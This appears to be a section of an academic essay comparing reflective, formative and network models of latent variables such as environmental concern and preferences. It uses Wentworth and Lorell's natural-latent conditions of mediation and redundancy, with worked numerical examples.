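Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017), in *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators*, reply to seven common criticisms of these indicators, including those about error and multiple dimensions. They argue that most of the criticisms arise because critics confuse causal indicators with composites, argue in a circle, or blame causal indicators for difficulties that all indicators share. Hardin (2017), in *A call for theory to support the use of causal-formative indicators*, finds several of their points convincing but thinks the case needs more theory.

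Bollen and Diamantopoulos call their article a minority report, and Guyon (2018), in *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs*, likewise says that most authors have rejected formative measurement. Guyon himself objects that a psychological attribute exists only if it has perceptible manifestations, so a variable with causes but no manifestations is not a psychological attribute. He accepts that researchers can compute an index of socioeconomic status, as long as they don't present it as a property of someone's mind.

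Much of this dispute concerns causal indicators, so a successful defence of them would help constructed preference more than revealed preference. A revealed preference theorist can accept Guyon's conclusion, because she does not claim that a utility function is a property of someone's mind. The most important objection to composites concerns where their weights come from.

### Weights that depend on the outcome

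Suppose a researcher knows how much each person in a town loves nature and dislikes waste, and wants to combine the two into a single variable called environmental concern. The data don't favour weights of 0.8 and 0.2 over weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom (2015), in *Calling Models With Causal Indicators "Measurement Models" Implies More Than They Can Deliver*, point out that even complete data on the causal indicators are compatible with infinitely many latent variables. Effect indicators are more informative because together they narrow down what their common cause could be.

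The researcher can set the weights by convention, for instance by making them equal. Otherwise she has to add an outcome and choose the weights that predict it best. Edwards quotes the sociologist David Heise, who wrote in 1972 that the resulting variable is "the composite that best predicts the dependent variable in the analysis". Another researcher who picks a different outcome may get a different variable and give it the same name.

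Suppose the best weights for predicting donations are 0.8 for love of nature and 0.2 for dislike of waste, while the best weights for predicting recycling are 0.2 and 0.8. If the two attitudes are uncorrelated and have the same variance, the correlation between the two composites is:

(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32 / 0.68 ≈ 0.47

Each composite accounts for only about 22 per cent of the variance in the other. Suppose Mara scores 1.5 on love of nature and −0.5 on dislike of waste, while a neighbour scores −0.5 and 1.5. On the donation weights, Mara's concern is 1.1 and the neighbour's is −0.1. On the recycling weights, the figures are reversed. If the attitudes are normally distributed, the two composites rank two randomly chosen residents' concern in opposite orders in about 34 per cent of cases.

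The problem shrinks if the components are correlated. If the two attitudes correlated at 0.8, the composites would correlate at 0.92, and the choice of weights would hardly matter. But Edwards reports that guidelines for formative measurement recommend removing redundant indicators and keeping distinct ones. Following these guidelines makes a composite more sensitive to its weights.

In real data, the weights can change a good deal with the choice of outcomes. Franke, Preacher and Rigdon (2008), in *Proportional structural effects of formative indicators*, analysed data on 331 films with a variable called "personnel attractiveness", formed from the power of a film's stars, director and producer. When the outcomes were the numbers of screens showing the film in its first two weeks, the stars had the largest weight, at 0.20, and the director's was 0.12. When the outcomes were ratings by critics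 and viewers, only the director had a statistically significant weight. For box office takings, all three weights were significant and the director's was the largest. A model with all eight outcomes, which also included video and DVD rentals, fitted very badly.

The three indicators also explained very little of the variable they were supposed to form. In the model of ratings they accounted for 2 per cent of its variance, so "personnel attractiveness" was almost entirely whatever made critics and viewers agree about a film. Rhemtulla and colleagues explain that this happens because a researcher has to assume, in order to estimate the model, that the outcomes are independent given the latent variable. This forces the latent variable to represent what the outcomes share, which may be far from what the researcher meant.

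Bollen (2007), in *Interpretational Confounding Is Due to Misspecification, Not to Type of Indicator*, replies that such cases show only that a model is wrong. The effects of causal indicators should not depend on which outcome is used. If the estimates change between outcomes by more than chance and differences of scale can explain, that is evidence that no single state connects these causes to these outcomes. Howell, Breivik and Wilcox, in *Is Formative Measurement Really Measurement?*, answer that researchers typically cannot detect such errors in practice.

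Franke and colleagues show that detection is at least sometimes possible. They used data on how well companies met their legal, economic and charitable responsibilities, with customer loyalty, business performance and employee commitment as outcomes. A common index of fit was 0.98 out of 1, which would satisfy most researchers. But further diagnostics suggested that the formative variable did not carry all the effects of the indicators, and the model fitted much better once it included direct effects of economic responsibility on the outcomes.

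Bollen and Bauldry reconcile the two sides by arguing that Howell and colleagues are right about composites and Bollen is right about causal indicators. Rhemtulla and colleagues accept that a correct model avoids the problem, but add that causal indicators do not help identify the latent variable once the model has the right effect indicators. Causal indicators can still help estimate the latent variable for one person, since knowing that someone has not eaten since yesterday helps us guess how hungry she is.

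### When a composite can be a cause

For a composite to work as a cause, a given change in it must have the same effect whichever components produce the change. Total cholesterol, whose two components are LDL and HDL cholesterol, shows how this can fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each unit of LDL raises a risk score for heart disease by 2 and each unit of HDL lowers it by 1. If a patient's total rises by 10 units, her risk score rises by 20 if the increase is all LDL, falls by 10 if it is all HDL, and rises by 5 if it is half of each.

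*Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates* uses this example and earlier work on socioeconomic status to derive a non-ambiguity criterion, under which a composite is coherent only if its components have the same effect on the outcomes of interest. If LDL and HDL each raised the risk score by 2 per unit, a 10-unit rise in the total would always add 20, and a doctor interested only in heart disease could ignore the difference between them. A composite can therefore be a cause even if its components are different things.

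The natural way to apply the criterion to a weighted composite is to compare the components' effects per unit of weight. With a single outcome and linear effects, we can always choose weights that satisfy it. In the cholesterol example, twice the LDL minus the HDL has an unambiguous effect on the risk score. With several outcomes, one set of weights has to suit them all, which is possible only if the components' effects are proportional across outcomes. If love of nature affects donations four times as strongly as it affects recycling, dislike of waste must do so too. But with the weights above, and composites that predict their outcomes equally strongly, dislike of waste affects donations only a quarter as strongly as it affects recycling, so no single variable for environmental concern could transmit both sets of effects.

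Multi-attribute value does better if we consider only Mara's choice of flat. Her weights reflect how much of one good she would exchange for another, so a five-point rise in a flat's value should increase her inclination to take it by the same amount whether the rise comes from lower rent or less noise. But lower rent and less noise may differ in how they affect how well she sleeps or how long she stays.

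### Composites built for a purpose

Cristian Larroulet Philippi's *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates* argues that a composite can be a legitimate variable without being a cause. It compares such variables with the adaptedness of an organism in evolutionary biology. A flying lemur has skin flaps for gliding, good night vision and mottled fur that hides it from predators. Its overall adaptedness depends on all of these, but they have no common unit. Population change is easier to calculate because births, deaths and migrants are all numbers of people.

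His solution is to weight each trait by how well it predicts survival in a given environment. The composite then estimates the animal's probability of surviving, given its traits. If biologists want to predict reproduction instead, the weights will change, as they should, because the outcome is different. This also answers the objection that the composite mixes unlike things, because it combines each trait's contribution to predicting one outcome.

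Adaptedness in this sense can be useful without causing anything. Biologists can use it to make predictions, and they can also try to explain it. Darwin wanted to know why organisms in general are so well suited to their environments, and that question is hard to state without an overall notion of how well suited they are. Since the composite isn't meant to be a cause, Larroulet Philippi thinks it need not meet the non-ambiguity criterion.

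This is a good defence of the two composites of environmental concern if we rename them. One estimates how much a person will donate, and the other how much she will recycle. These are different quantities, so a modest correlation of 0.47 between them is not puzzling.

The defence is harder to apply to a composite of everything Mara values. Biologists can record whether a lemur survives without first deciding what adaptedness is, so we need to find a comparable outcome for Mara that we can record without first deciding what value is.

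One option is to choose weights that predict her future choices. These would be useful to a shop or a political party, but they would also reflect her habits, constraints and false beliefs. The missing paper bin would count, because it helps predict how little she will recycle next year. A composite tailored to Tony's choices would predict that he will keep going to Pizza Bella Napoli as long as he thinks the other restaurant is closed. A mentalist would deny that these forecasts of behaviour measure value.

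Another candidate is how satisfied Mara will be with her life. This avoids some of the problems with false beliefs, but it gives no weight to anything she cares about but will never experience. If she wants the river to be clean a century from now, its cleanliness then gets a weight of zero because it can't affect how satisfied she is with her life.

We could instead tailor the composite to what Mara would endorse after careful reflection, which is closer to what people usually mean by a person's values. But the composite would then only predict a judgement of Mara's, and the questions we asked about her preferences apply to that judgement too. It may result from a lasting state, in which case a reflective model would be appropriate. Or she may construct it when she reflects, and reach a different judgement if she starts from different considerations.

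Mara could also choose the weights herself. Kruasom notes that the rule for combining scores may be normative rather than estimated from data. A decision analyst who asks Mara for her weights can treat them this way, as a policy she adopts, and the composite then doesn't need an outcome to predict. But suppose that after a year by the river, she says she had given rent too much weight all along. She is treating her old weights as an attempt to get something right, and we cannot find out what that was from a composite built with those weights.

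## What a natural latent requires and how the two models compare

When Ana says Mara cares about the environment, she assumes that Ben can pick out the same thing, even though he may have organised what he knows about the town differently. Wentworth and Lorell state two conditions, mediation and redundancy, under which that assumption is safe. A reflective latent variable satisfies mediation by definition, but it satisfies redundancy only if its indicators are numerous or closely tied to it. A composite of independent parts satisfies neither.

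### Mediation and redundancy

Both conditions relate a latent variable Λ to a set of observed variables, X₁ to Xₙ. Λ mediates between the observed variables if they are locally independent, as in the standard reflective model:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ)

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate mediation with repeated rolls of a die whose bias (how likely it is to land on each face) is unknown. Early rolls help predict later ones because they are evidence about the bias, but anyone who already knew the bias would learn nothing about one roll from another.

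Redundancy requires that each observed variable determine Λ on its own, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = … = fₙ(Xₙ) for some functions f₁ to fₙ. For example, if we cut up a close-up photograph of a red bicycle, we could tell the bicycle's colour from any piece.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container very nearly satisfies them. We can measure it in any small region of the gas, and once we know it, learning the positions and speeds of the molecules in one region gives us almost no information about those in a distant region.

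Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell allow for errors, which they measure in bits. One bit is our uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If we are 90 per cent sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question, our uncertainty is about 0.47 bits. Λ is approximately redundant if

H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i

where H(Λ | Xᵢ) is the average uncertainty about Λ that remains for someone who has seen only Xᵢ, and ε is a small number. With two observed variables, the mediation error is the number of bits that one still tells us about the other once we know Λ.

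*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) notes that other definitions of "approximately determined" may not agree with this one. Suppose Ben can work out a random 1,000-bit password from a clue 99 per cent of the time, but learns nothing from the clue the rest of the time. His average uncertainty is about 10 bits, even though he is nearly always right.

### Why a mediator determines a redundant variable

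Suppose Ben's variable mediates between donations and votes, and Ana can compute her own variable from donations alone or from votes alone. Among people with the same value on Ben's variable, donations and votes are independent, so what Ana computes from donations is independent of what she computes from votes. But she gets the same answer both times. A quantity can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary, so these people must all have the same value on Ana's variable. Ben's variable therefore determines hers.

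Wentworth and Lorell prove a version of this result that tolerates error. If Ben's variable mediates to within ε_med, and Ana's variable is redundant to within ε_red, then

H(Ana's variable | Ben's variable) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

The redundancy error counts twice because the proof uses it once for donations and once for votes.

In one example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Before she starts, she considers every possible bias equally likely. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority result in the first batch is approximately redundant, because the second batch nearly always has the same majority. Someone who has seen only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first majority, almost all of it due to coins that are close to fair. The bound implies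 that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

The bound is loose here. Carol can determine the first majority from the first batch, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero and the bound falls to 0.058 bits. The actual value is about 0.04 bits.

### What Ana can guarantee

A natural latent is the least informative mediator, since every other mediator determines it. It is also the most informative redundant variable, since it determines every other redundant variable. If Ana and Ben both use natural latents over the same observations, each can compute the other's variable from their own.

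The guarantee for Ana assumes that she and Ben agree on the probability of every combination of observations, that they divide the observations into the same two parts, such as donations and votes, and that each uses a latent variable that mediates between those parts. Wentworth and Lorell prove that, under these assumptions, Ana can be certain her variable is a function of Ben's, whichever variable he uses, if and only if hers is also redundant.

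Redundancy is also necessary, because Ben could use the donation figure itself as his latent variable. That figure mediates trivially, since once we know how much someone donated, their vote adds no information about the donation. Ben could use the vote for the same reason, so the donation and the vote must each be enough to determine Ana's variable.

The guarantee comes from redundancy, and mediation excludes empty variables. If Ana assigned everyone in town the number 7, Ben could recover her variable from anything, but it would explain nothing about how people donate or vote.

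Even when the assumptions hold, Ana's guarantee covers only one direction, so Ben's variable may contain a great deal that hers doesn't. The guarantee also shows that a translation exists but doesn't provide one. Wentworth and Lorell point out that two people who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

If Ana and Ben did not agree on probabilities, as assumed here, their natural latents could differ greatly, even if a little evidence would be enough to change either one's mind. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes two agents who observe two strings of a million bits each. One is almost certain that the second string is a copy of the first, and the other is almost certain that the strings are unrelated. Each gives the other's theory a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. The content of the first string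 is a natural latent for the first agent, and a constant is a natural latent for the second, both to within about a billionth of a bit. Fifty bits of evidence would be enough to persuade either agent of the other's theory, but their latents differ by a million bits.

These agents arguably disagree about something important, and the essay accepts that their probabilities are intuitively very different. It also shows that one special kind of natural latent carries over between agents whose predictions are close, although the error bound grows with the number of observed variables. So if Ana and Ben only roughly agree about the town, Ana needs to know what kind of disagreement remains before she can rely on the guarantee.

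### A reflective variable with ten indicators

Suppose researchers in Mara's town measure environmental concern with ten indicators. Each has a loading of 0.7, so any two of them correlate at 0.49. Assuming normal distributions, the share of the variance in concern that k of these indicators capture is:

0.49k / (1 + 0.49(k − 1))

One indicator captures 49 per cent, five capture 83 per cent and all ten capture 91 per cent. A single indicator is therefore far from determining how much someone cares. Even a guess from one indicator about whether the person cares more than average would be right only about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. If each indicator has to determine the latent variable on its own, this reflective variable fails the redundancy condition.

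Wentworth and Lorell suggest grouping observations when there are many. We can treat the first five indicators as one observation and the other five as another. Mediation still holds, because if all ten indicators are independent given concern, so are the two groups. Redundancy improves a good deal. The two groups now agree on whether a person is above average about 81 per cent of the time, and someone who has seen one group has about 0.43 bits of uncertainty about the answer. With two groups of fifty indicators, agreement rises to about 94 per cent and the uncertainty falls to 0.15 bits.

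Weaker indicators do much worse. If they correlate at only 0.1 (loadings of about 0.32), two halves of five indicators each agree about 62 per cent of the time. Researchers would need 81 such indicators to capture 90 per cent of the variance in concern, a reliability of 0.9, and 162 for each half to reach that level. So a latent variable can cause all its indicators, as the reflective model requires, without being close to natural over the data anyone has collected.

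The extreme case is two flips of a coin with an unknown bias. In *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell point out that no variable is a good natural latent here, because two flips aren't enough to identify the bias. The obvious candidates all fail, assuming again that every bias is equally likely. The bias mediates exactly, but one flip tells us little about it. The result of the first flip also mediates, but the second flip matches it only two times in three, so seeing only the second flip leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty about the first. A constant is perfectly redundant, but it explains none of the dependence between the flips.

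That connection amounts to only 0.08 bits, so the constant's error looks small by itself, but whether an error is acceptable depends on how much there was to explain.

### Exact and approximate natural latents

Adding indicators brings concern closer to being a natural latent but never makes it exactly one. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) explains why by relating the two conditions to older work in information theory. In 1973 Gács and Körner asked how much information two people can extract, each from their own data, and be certain to agree on. In 1975 Wyner asked for the simplest variable that completely explains the connection between two sets of data. An exact natural latent exists only if one variable answers both questions.

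A little noise is enough to make the answers differ. Suppose two clerks record who voted in a town where half the residents did. If their records always match, whether someone voted is an exact natural latent containing one bit per resident. Now suppose a coin toss replaces one in a hundred of the second clerk's entries. The records still share 0.955 bits per resident, but the clerks can no longer both state something informative about a resident and be certain they agree. If the second clerk gets one entry in ten wrong, the records share 0.53 bits per resident, but even the simplest complete explanation of their agreement contains 0.87, so it includes information that the records do not share.

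The same thing happens with normally distributed indicators, which are the standard reflective case. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) shows that unless two such indicators correlate perfectly, only a constant is exactly redundant over them. It then calculates how close to natural a variable can be. Stating a continuous quantity exactly would take infinitely many bits, so the essay measures redundancy error differently, as what one half of the data would add to our knowledge of the latent variable if we had already seen the other half. For any latent variable and any two halves:

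sum of the two redundancy errors = information in the latent variable − information the halves share + mediation error

Here "information in the latent variable" means the information it provides about the two halves together. For concern measured by ten indicators, this is 1.70 bits. The halves share 0.83 bits and the mediation error is zero, so the redundancy errors add up to the remaining 0.87 bits, or about 0.44 for each half.

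This error grows with more data. It is 0.49 bits with 100 indicators and approaches half a bit as the number of indicators increases, even though the two halves agree more and more often about who is above average. This happens because the second half always doubles the amount of data, which roughly halves the remaining variance in our estimate. Halving a variance provides half a bit of information, however small the variance was. The two halves agree on more and more digits of a person's concern, but the second half still improves our knowledge of the next digit. The essay finds the same half-bit error in a version of the die example in which two people estimate the bias from separate runs of rolls, so the effect isn't limited to normal distributions.

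Ana can reduce the redundancy error by using a slightly vaguer variable. If she leaves 0.05 bits of the agreement between the ten-indicator halves unexplained, the redundancy error falls from 0.44 bits to 0.27. If she wants both errors to be equal, she can reduce them to about 0.17 bits each. With 100 indicators, this minimum rises to 0.20 bits, and it never exceeds 0.21 however much data she has.

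These errors matter less when the halves share more information. With ten indicators, an error of 0.17 bits is a fifth of the 0.83 bits that the halves share. With 100 indicators, the halves share 2.3 bits and the error is about 9 per cent of that. In this relative sense, adding enough indicators makes a reflective variable as natural as we like, provided the indicators are connected only through the latent variable.

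### A composite of ten independent parts

Suppose instead that Ana computes an index of everything people in the town value by adding up ten scores, for things such as clean rivers, church music and quick trains. The scores have equal variance and happen to be independent. Correlated scores would give different results.

Each score accounts for 10 per cent of the variance in the index, so five scores account for 50 per cent. The two halves are independent, so if the first five scores add up to more than average, the other five are as likely to be below average as above it, and the halves agree 50 per cent of the time. If Ana extends the index to 100 independent scores, each accounts for 1 per cent of the variance and the halves still agree 50 per cent of the time. In the reflective model, the same increase raises agreement from 81 to 94 per cent.

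Mediation fails too, because the ten scores are independent until we learn the value of the index, and then they become dependent. If someone with an average total cares a great deal about clean rivers, they must care less than average about the other nine things taken together. Among people with the same total, any two scores correlate at −1/9, or about −0.11. The two halves correlate at −1, because we can subtract the first half from the total to find the second.

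| With ten indicators | Reflective variable, loadings of 0.7 | Composite of independent parts |
|---|---|---|
| Variance captured by one indicator | 49% | 10% |
| Variance captured by five indicators | 83% | 50% |
| Variance captured by nine indicators | 90% | 90% |
| Variance captured by all ten | 91% | 100% |
| How often the halves agree on who is above average | 81% | 50% |
| Correlation between two indicators, given the latent variable | 0 | −0.11 |
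| Correlation between the two halves, given the latent variable | 0 | −1 |

For Ben, the ten scores are unrelated facts about a person. He needs no latent variable, or equivalently only a constant one, to predict them as well as Ana does. Ana cannot recover her index from a constant, so she has no guarantee that Ben's way of thinking contains anything like it.

Ana can still explain the index to Ben. If she lists the ten indicators and their weights, and Ben has everyone's scores, he can calculate the same values. The composite has an advantage here, because the ten indicators determine it completely but leave 9 per cent of the variance in the reflective variable unexplained. But Ana can't say "what people value" and expect Ben to have arrived at the same weighted sum independently.

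### Why an exact average is different from a bias

The difference between a composite and a latent variable can matter even when their values are nearly equal. Suppose we roll a die 1,000 times. Wentworth and Lorell treat the die's bias as an approximate natural latent over the first 500 rolls and the last 500. Either half gives a good estimate of the bias, and once we know the bias, neither half helps us predict the other.

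The average frequencies in the 1,000 rolls will be very close to the bias, but they don't do equally well, as Wentworth and Lorell explain in their 2023 post. If we know the exact frequencies, we know how many times each face came up. If we also know 999 of the rolls, we can work out the last one with certainty by counting which face is missing. So the rolls are not independent given the exact frequencies, and mediation fails.

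Redundancy fails as well. Someone who has seen all the rolls but one lacks as much information about the exact frequencies as about the last roll, which is 2.6 bits for a fair die. Someone who has seen only the first 500 knows much less about them. Even if they knew the die was fair, the number of sixes in the other 500 rolls would have a standard deviation of about 8.

The last few digits of the frequencies cause a problem because they depend on how particular rolls happened to land, while the first few reflect the bias. Wentworth and Lorell avoid this by drawing a value at random from the range of biases that the rolls make plausible. The result is close to the average frequencies, but the random variation hides the digits that would reveal a single roll.

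The same distinction applies to test scores. With 100 indicators and loadings of 0.7, a person's total score correlates with their concern at 0.995, so the total is an excellent estimate of concern. The two halves of the test are independent given the person's actual concern. But if a researcher defines her variable as the exact total, the halves correlate at −1 given that variable, just as they do for the composite of independent parts. Whether the variable is natural therefore depends on whether the researcher uses the total as an estimate or as a definition.

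### Dropping one indicator or half of them

Wentworth and Lorell used a weaker form of redundancy in 2023. It requires only that we can still work out Λ when we leave out any one of the observed variables:

H(Λ | all the observed variables except Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i

This leave-one-out condition suits cases like the die, where no single roll reveals the bias but any 999 of the 1,000 rolls give almost the same estimate. It also resembles how researchers drop a question from a survey and check that the results barely change.

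If there is no error, leave-one-out redundancy is enough for Ana's guarantee. When two people have the same value on Ben's mediator, we can change the first person's indicators into the second person's one at a time. Every combination along the way is possible because the indicators are independent given the mediator. No single change can affect Ana's variable, because the other indicators determine it. The two people must therefore have the same value on her variable.

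When there are errors, each of those changes may shift Ana's variable slightly, and 1,000 slight shifts can add up to a large one. This is why Wentworth and Lorell's error bound for the leave-one-out condition grows with the number of observed variables.

Leaving out one part of a sum of 1,000 independent parts removes only 0.1 per cent of the variance, so the sum of the other 999 is nearly the same. If we judge the sum by how little it changes when one part is left out, it looks extremely robust, even though the first 500 parts carry no information about the last 500.

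We can measure this in bits if the parts are 1,000 tosses of a fair coin and Ana's variable is whether more than 500 come up heads. A missing toss matters only if exactly 500 of the other 999 are heads, which happens about 2.5 per cent of the time, so someone who has seen all but one toss has just 0.025 bits of uncertainty about Ana's variable. Someone who has seen only half the tosses has 0.72 bits. Ben knows that the coin is fair and needs no latent variable to predict the tosses, so someone who has only his variable has the full bit of uncertainty about Ana's. A bound that adds up 1,000 errors of 0.025 bits comes to 25 bits, which is useless because Ana's variable contains only one bit.

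Even with ten indicators, leaving one out doesn't distinguish the two models, because the remaining nine capture 90 per cent of the variance in both the reflective variable and the composite. Comparing one half of the indicators with the other distinguishes them clearly, and the difference grows with the number of indicators. With 1,000 indicators and loadings of 0.7, the two halves of the reflective measure agree about 98 per cent of the time on whether someone is above average, while the halves of the composite agree only 50 per cent of the time. Even if the loadings are only 0.1, so that any two indicators correlate at 0.01, the halves of a 1,000-indicator reflective measure agree about 81 per cent of the time.

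## Whether redundancy needs a common cause

The formula for a composite does not require its indicators to correlate. So if environmental concern is the average of Mara's four indicators, and Ben can work out people's averages from their votes alone, something other than the formula must connect the votes to the other three indicators. In a reflective model, the common cause connects them.

Redundancy requires indicators that depend strongly on one another, because if each half of the data determines a variable, the two halves must share at least as many bits of information as the variable contains. A formative model does not supply that dependence, which is the main argument for thinking that only a reflective variable can be redundant. The argument is only partly right, because the dependence can also come from something other than a common cause.

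### Consistent choices

Suppose Mara compares five ways of getting to work, two at a time. There are ten pairs and 1,024 possible patterns of choice, but only 120 patterns are consistent, one for each ranking. If her choices are consistent and every ranking is equally likely, her ranking contains 6.9 bits of information. A revealed preference theorist regards this ranking as a composite of her choices.

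Suppose Ben has seen nine of the ten choices. If a third option ranks between the two in the missing pair, he can infer the missing choice from the others. If the two options are neighbours in the ranking, he can't tell which comes first and has one bit of uncertainty. Four of the ten pairs are neighbours, so his average uncertainty is 0.4 bits. With 100 options, only 99 of the 4,950 pairs are neighbours, so the average falls to 0.02 bits, compared with about 525 bits for the whole ranking. Whatever produced the choices, the ranking satisfies the mediation condition exactly, because it fixes every choice, and comes close to satisfying leave-one-out redundancy.

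Split-half redundancy is more demanding. Suppose Ben sees a random half of the 4,950 choices. Only a direct comparison can settle the order of two neighbours, so about half of the neighbouring pairs remain unsettled. The exact order fails the test because Ben still has 40 to 100 bits of uncertainty about it.

Most individual preferences pass this test, though. If we name two of the 100 options in advance, the half of the choices that Ben has seen determines their order more than 96 per cent of the time, because it usually includes either that comparison or a chain of others that implies it. So Ana can expect Ben to recover almost any single preference, such as "Mara prefers the train to the car", but not the whole list in order.

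Computer scientists who build rankings from comparisons face the same limit. Heckel, Simchowitz and colleagues (2018) note in *Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* that an exact ranking typically takes too many comparisons to be practical, while an approximate one is often good enough. Rankings that reflect only a few underlying dimensions need still less data. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) shows that the correct order of a random subset of the objects in such a ranking nearly determines the order of the rest, and does so more closely as the subset grows.

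All of this depends on people choosing consistently, which they do not always do. In *Preferences*, Guala describes a buyer choosing between cars X, Y and Z. X is the most comfortable, Z is the fastest and Y has the best price, and each car comes second on one of the other two attributes. To save effort, the buyer always picks the car that is better on most attributes, and so chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. No ranking fits these choices, and we could not have inferred the third from the other two.

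Guala shows that a hiring committee can produce a cycle by majority vote, with Smith beating Jones, Jones beating Brown and Brown beating Smith. Suppose the committee adopts a rule that a later decision may not contradict what earlier votes imply. After the first two votes, the rule places Smith above Brown, although most members prefer Brown. The committee's choices are now consistent, and anyone who knows the rule can infer a missing choice from the others. But the ranking did not exist before the votes, so it can't have caused them.

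### Attitudes as networks

Guala's committee becomes consistent because its earlier decisions constrain its later ones. Some psychologists think that the parts of an attitude constrain each other similarly. On their view, an attitude is the network that someone's beliefs, feelings and habits form by influencing one another, rather than a hidden cause of them or a score that a researcher calculates from them.

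Fried (2017), in *What are psychological constructs?*, compares this view with the reflective and formative models and links it to the idea that psychological attributes emerge from complex systems. This view differs from most research on political attitudes. *An attitude network analysis of post-national citizenship identities* points out that researchers usually treat environmentalism, liberalism and other "-isms" as latent variables that cause people's answers.

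The best-developed version is the causal attitude network model of Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues (2016), in *Toward a Formalized Account of Attitudes*. In one example, someone who believes that snakes are dangerous comes to fear them, and someone who believes that snakes keep nature in balance is more likely to think them useful. In a longer example, Bob, an American voter in the 2008 election, first decides that Barack Obama is honest, and then that he is moral and cares about people like Bob. Later he concludes that Obama is competent, begins to feel hopeful, puts a sticker on his car and votes for him. Once the network has formed, the influence runs both ways, so anything that strengthens Bob's belief that Obama cares about people also strengthens his belief that Obama is honest.

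Dalege and colleagues object to the reflective model's assumption of local independence because a person's beliefs and feelings affect each other, unlike two thermometers in the same room. They also object to its assumption that indicators are interchangeable apart from error. If a single latent variable caused all of a person's beliefs about Obama, a genuine change in one belief would have to come with a corresponding change in all the others, but people's attitudes seem to contain more internal conflict than that.

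Guala reaches a related conclusion about preferences, though he does not propose a network. In his view, a preference is a disposition to choose in certain ways given one's beliefs, and different mechanisms can produce it on different occasions. For example, Tony once fell ill after eating pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since. The first time he felt queasy, the second time he remembered the illness and decided against it, and by the third time refusing had become a habit. It is still correct to say that he prefers not to eat it. Explaining his preference is a task for psychology, whereas a committee's voting rules may explain its preferences.

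### How a network produces a latent variable

The simplest network model comes from the physics of magnets, where it is known as the Curie–Weiss model. Suppose a person has n beliefs, feelings and habits concerning the environment. Each is either favourable, which we score as 1, or unfavourable, which we score as −1. Let S be the sum of the scores. The probability of any particular combination is

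P(x₁, …, xₙ) = exp(KS²/2n) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number K is the coupling, which represents how strongly each element depends on the average of the others. If K is zero, the elements are independent. If K is large, combinations in which most elements agree are much more likely than evenly divided ones.

This model contains no latent variable, but we can introduce one with a standard integral:

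exp(KS²/2n) = √(n/2πK) ∫ exp(θS − nθ²/2K) dθ

The left side contains the square of S, which links every element to every other. On the right, S appears without a square, so exp(θS) is simply exp(θx₁) × … × exp(θxₙ), with one factor for each element. After rearranging, we get

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ f(θ) p(x₁ | θ) × … × p(xₙ | θ) dθ

p(xᵢ | θ) = exp(θxᵢ) / (exp(θ) + exp(−θ))

where f(θ) is a probability distribution for θ. The elements are now independent given θ, exactly as in a reflective model. In fact this is a Rasch model, the model that fitted the coin tosses earlier, with equally difficult questions.

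Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, give this derivation and credit the key step to Mark Kac. They extend it to networks whose connections vary in strength, which may need several latent variables instead of one. They also suggest that the equivalence explains why latent variable models often fit well even when they are implausible as theories. In depression, for example, it seems more likely that sleeping badly leads to tiredness and poor concentration than that one hidden cause separately produces all three.

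The equivalence weakens the objection about local independence. Dalege and colleagues may be right that beliefs influence each other, but the beliefs can still be independent given some variable. In *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks*, Kistermann, Marsman and colleagues (2026) therefore urge researchers to distinguish a statistical model from a theory of the psychology behind it.

It also matters what θ is. We can work backwards from the same equations to find the distribution of θ for someone whose beliefs we know. It is a normal distribution with a mean of K times the average score and a variance of K/n, so

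θ = (K/n)x₁ + … + (K/n)xₙ + ζ

where ζ is random noise. This is the formative equation. A researcher could calculate the average of someone's beliefs, multiply it by K, add some noise, and obtain a variable that makes the beliefs independent. The noise is necessary for the same reason as in the die example, where the exact average frequencies reveal the last roll. So one variable can satisfy the reflective equations and the formative equation together.

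### Weak and strong coupling

Mediation holds in this network at any coupling strength, but redundancy depends on how strong the coupling is. Each element responds to the average of the others. If every element in a very large network starts out favourable and the coupling is 0.5, the average falls from 1 to 0.46, then to 0.23 and 0.11, and the agreement disappears. With a coupling of 1.5, the average falls from 1 to 0.91, then to 0.88 and 0.87, and settles at about 0.86. At this stronger coupling, it settles at about −0.86 if the elements start out unfavourable.

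When the coupling is below 1, a large network has no shared state, and observing a few elements reveals almost nothing about the rest. Above 1, the network is in one of two states, mostly favourable or mostly unfavourable. At a coupling of 1.5, each element matches the majority 93 per cent of the time, and the majority among any five elements matches the majority of the whole network with a probability of 0.997. Observing one element leaves 0.37 bits of uncertainty about the state of the network, and observing five leaves about 0.02.

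The state also comes close to mediating. Given the state, one half of a large network provides only about 0.045 bits of information about the other half, however many elements there are. The state, meaning whether Mara's attitude is mostly favourable, is therefore a good natural latent, even though the attitude consists entirely of the elements.

The contrast is smaller in networks the size of a questionnaire. With ten elements and a coupling of 1.5, the two halves of five have the same majority 92 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for the reflective model with loadings of 0.7. With a coupling of 0.5, the figure is 61 per cent, not much higher than the 50 per cent for a composite of independent parts.

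These figures describe repeated draws from one network. They apply to Mara's town only if her neighbours' attitudes are connected to one another in roughly the same way as hers, or to Mara alone if we observe her on many separate occasions.

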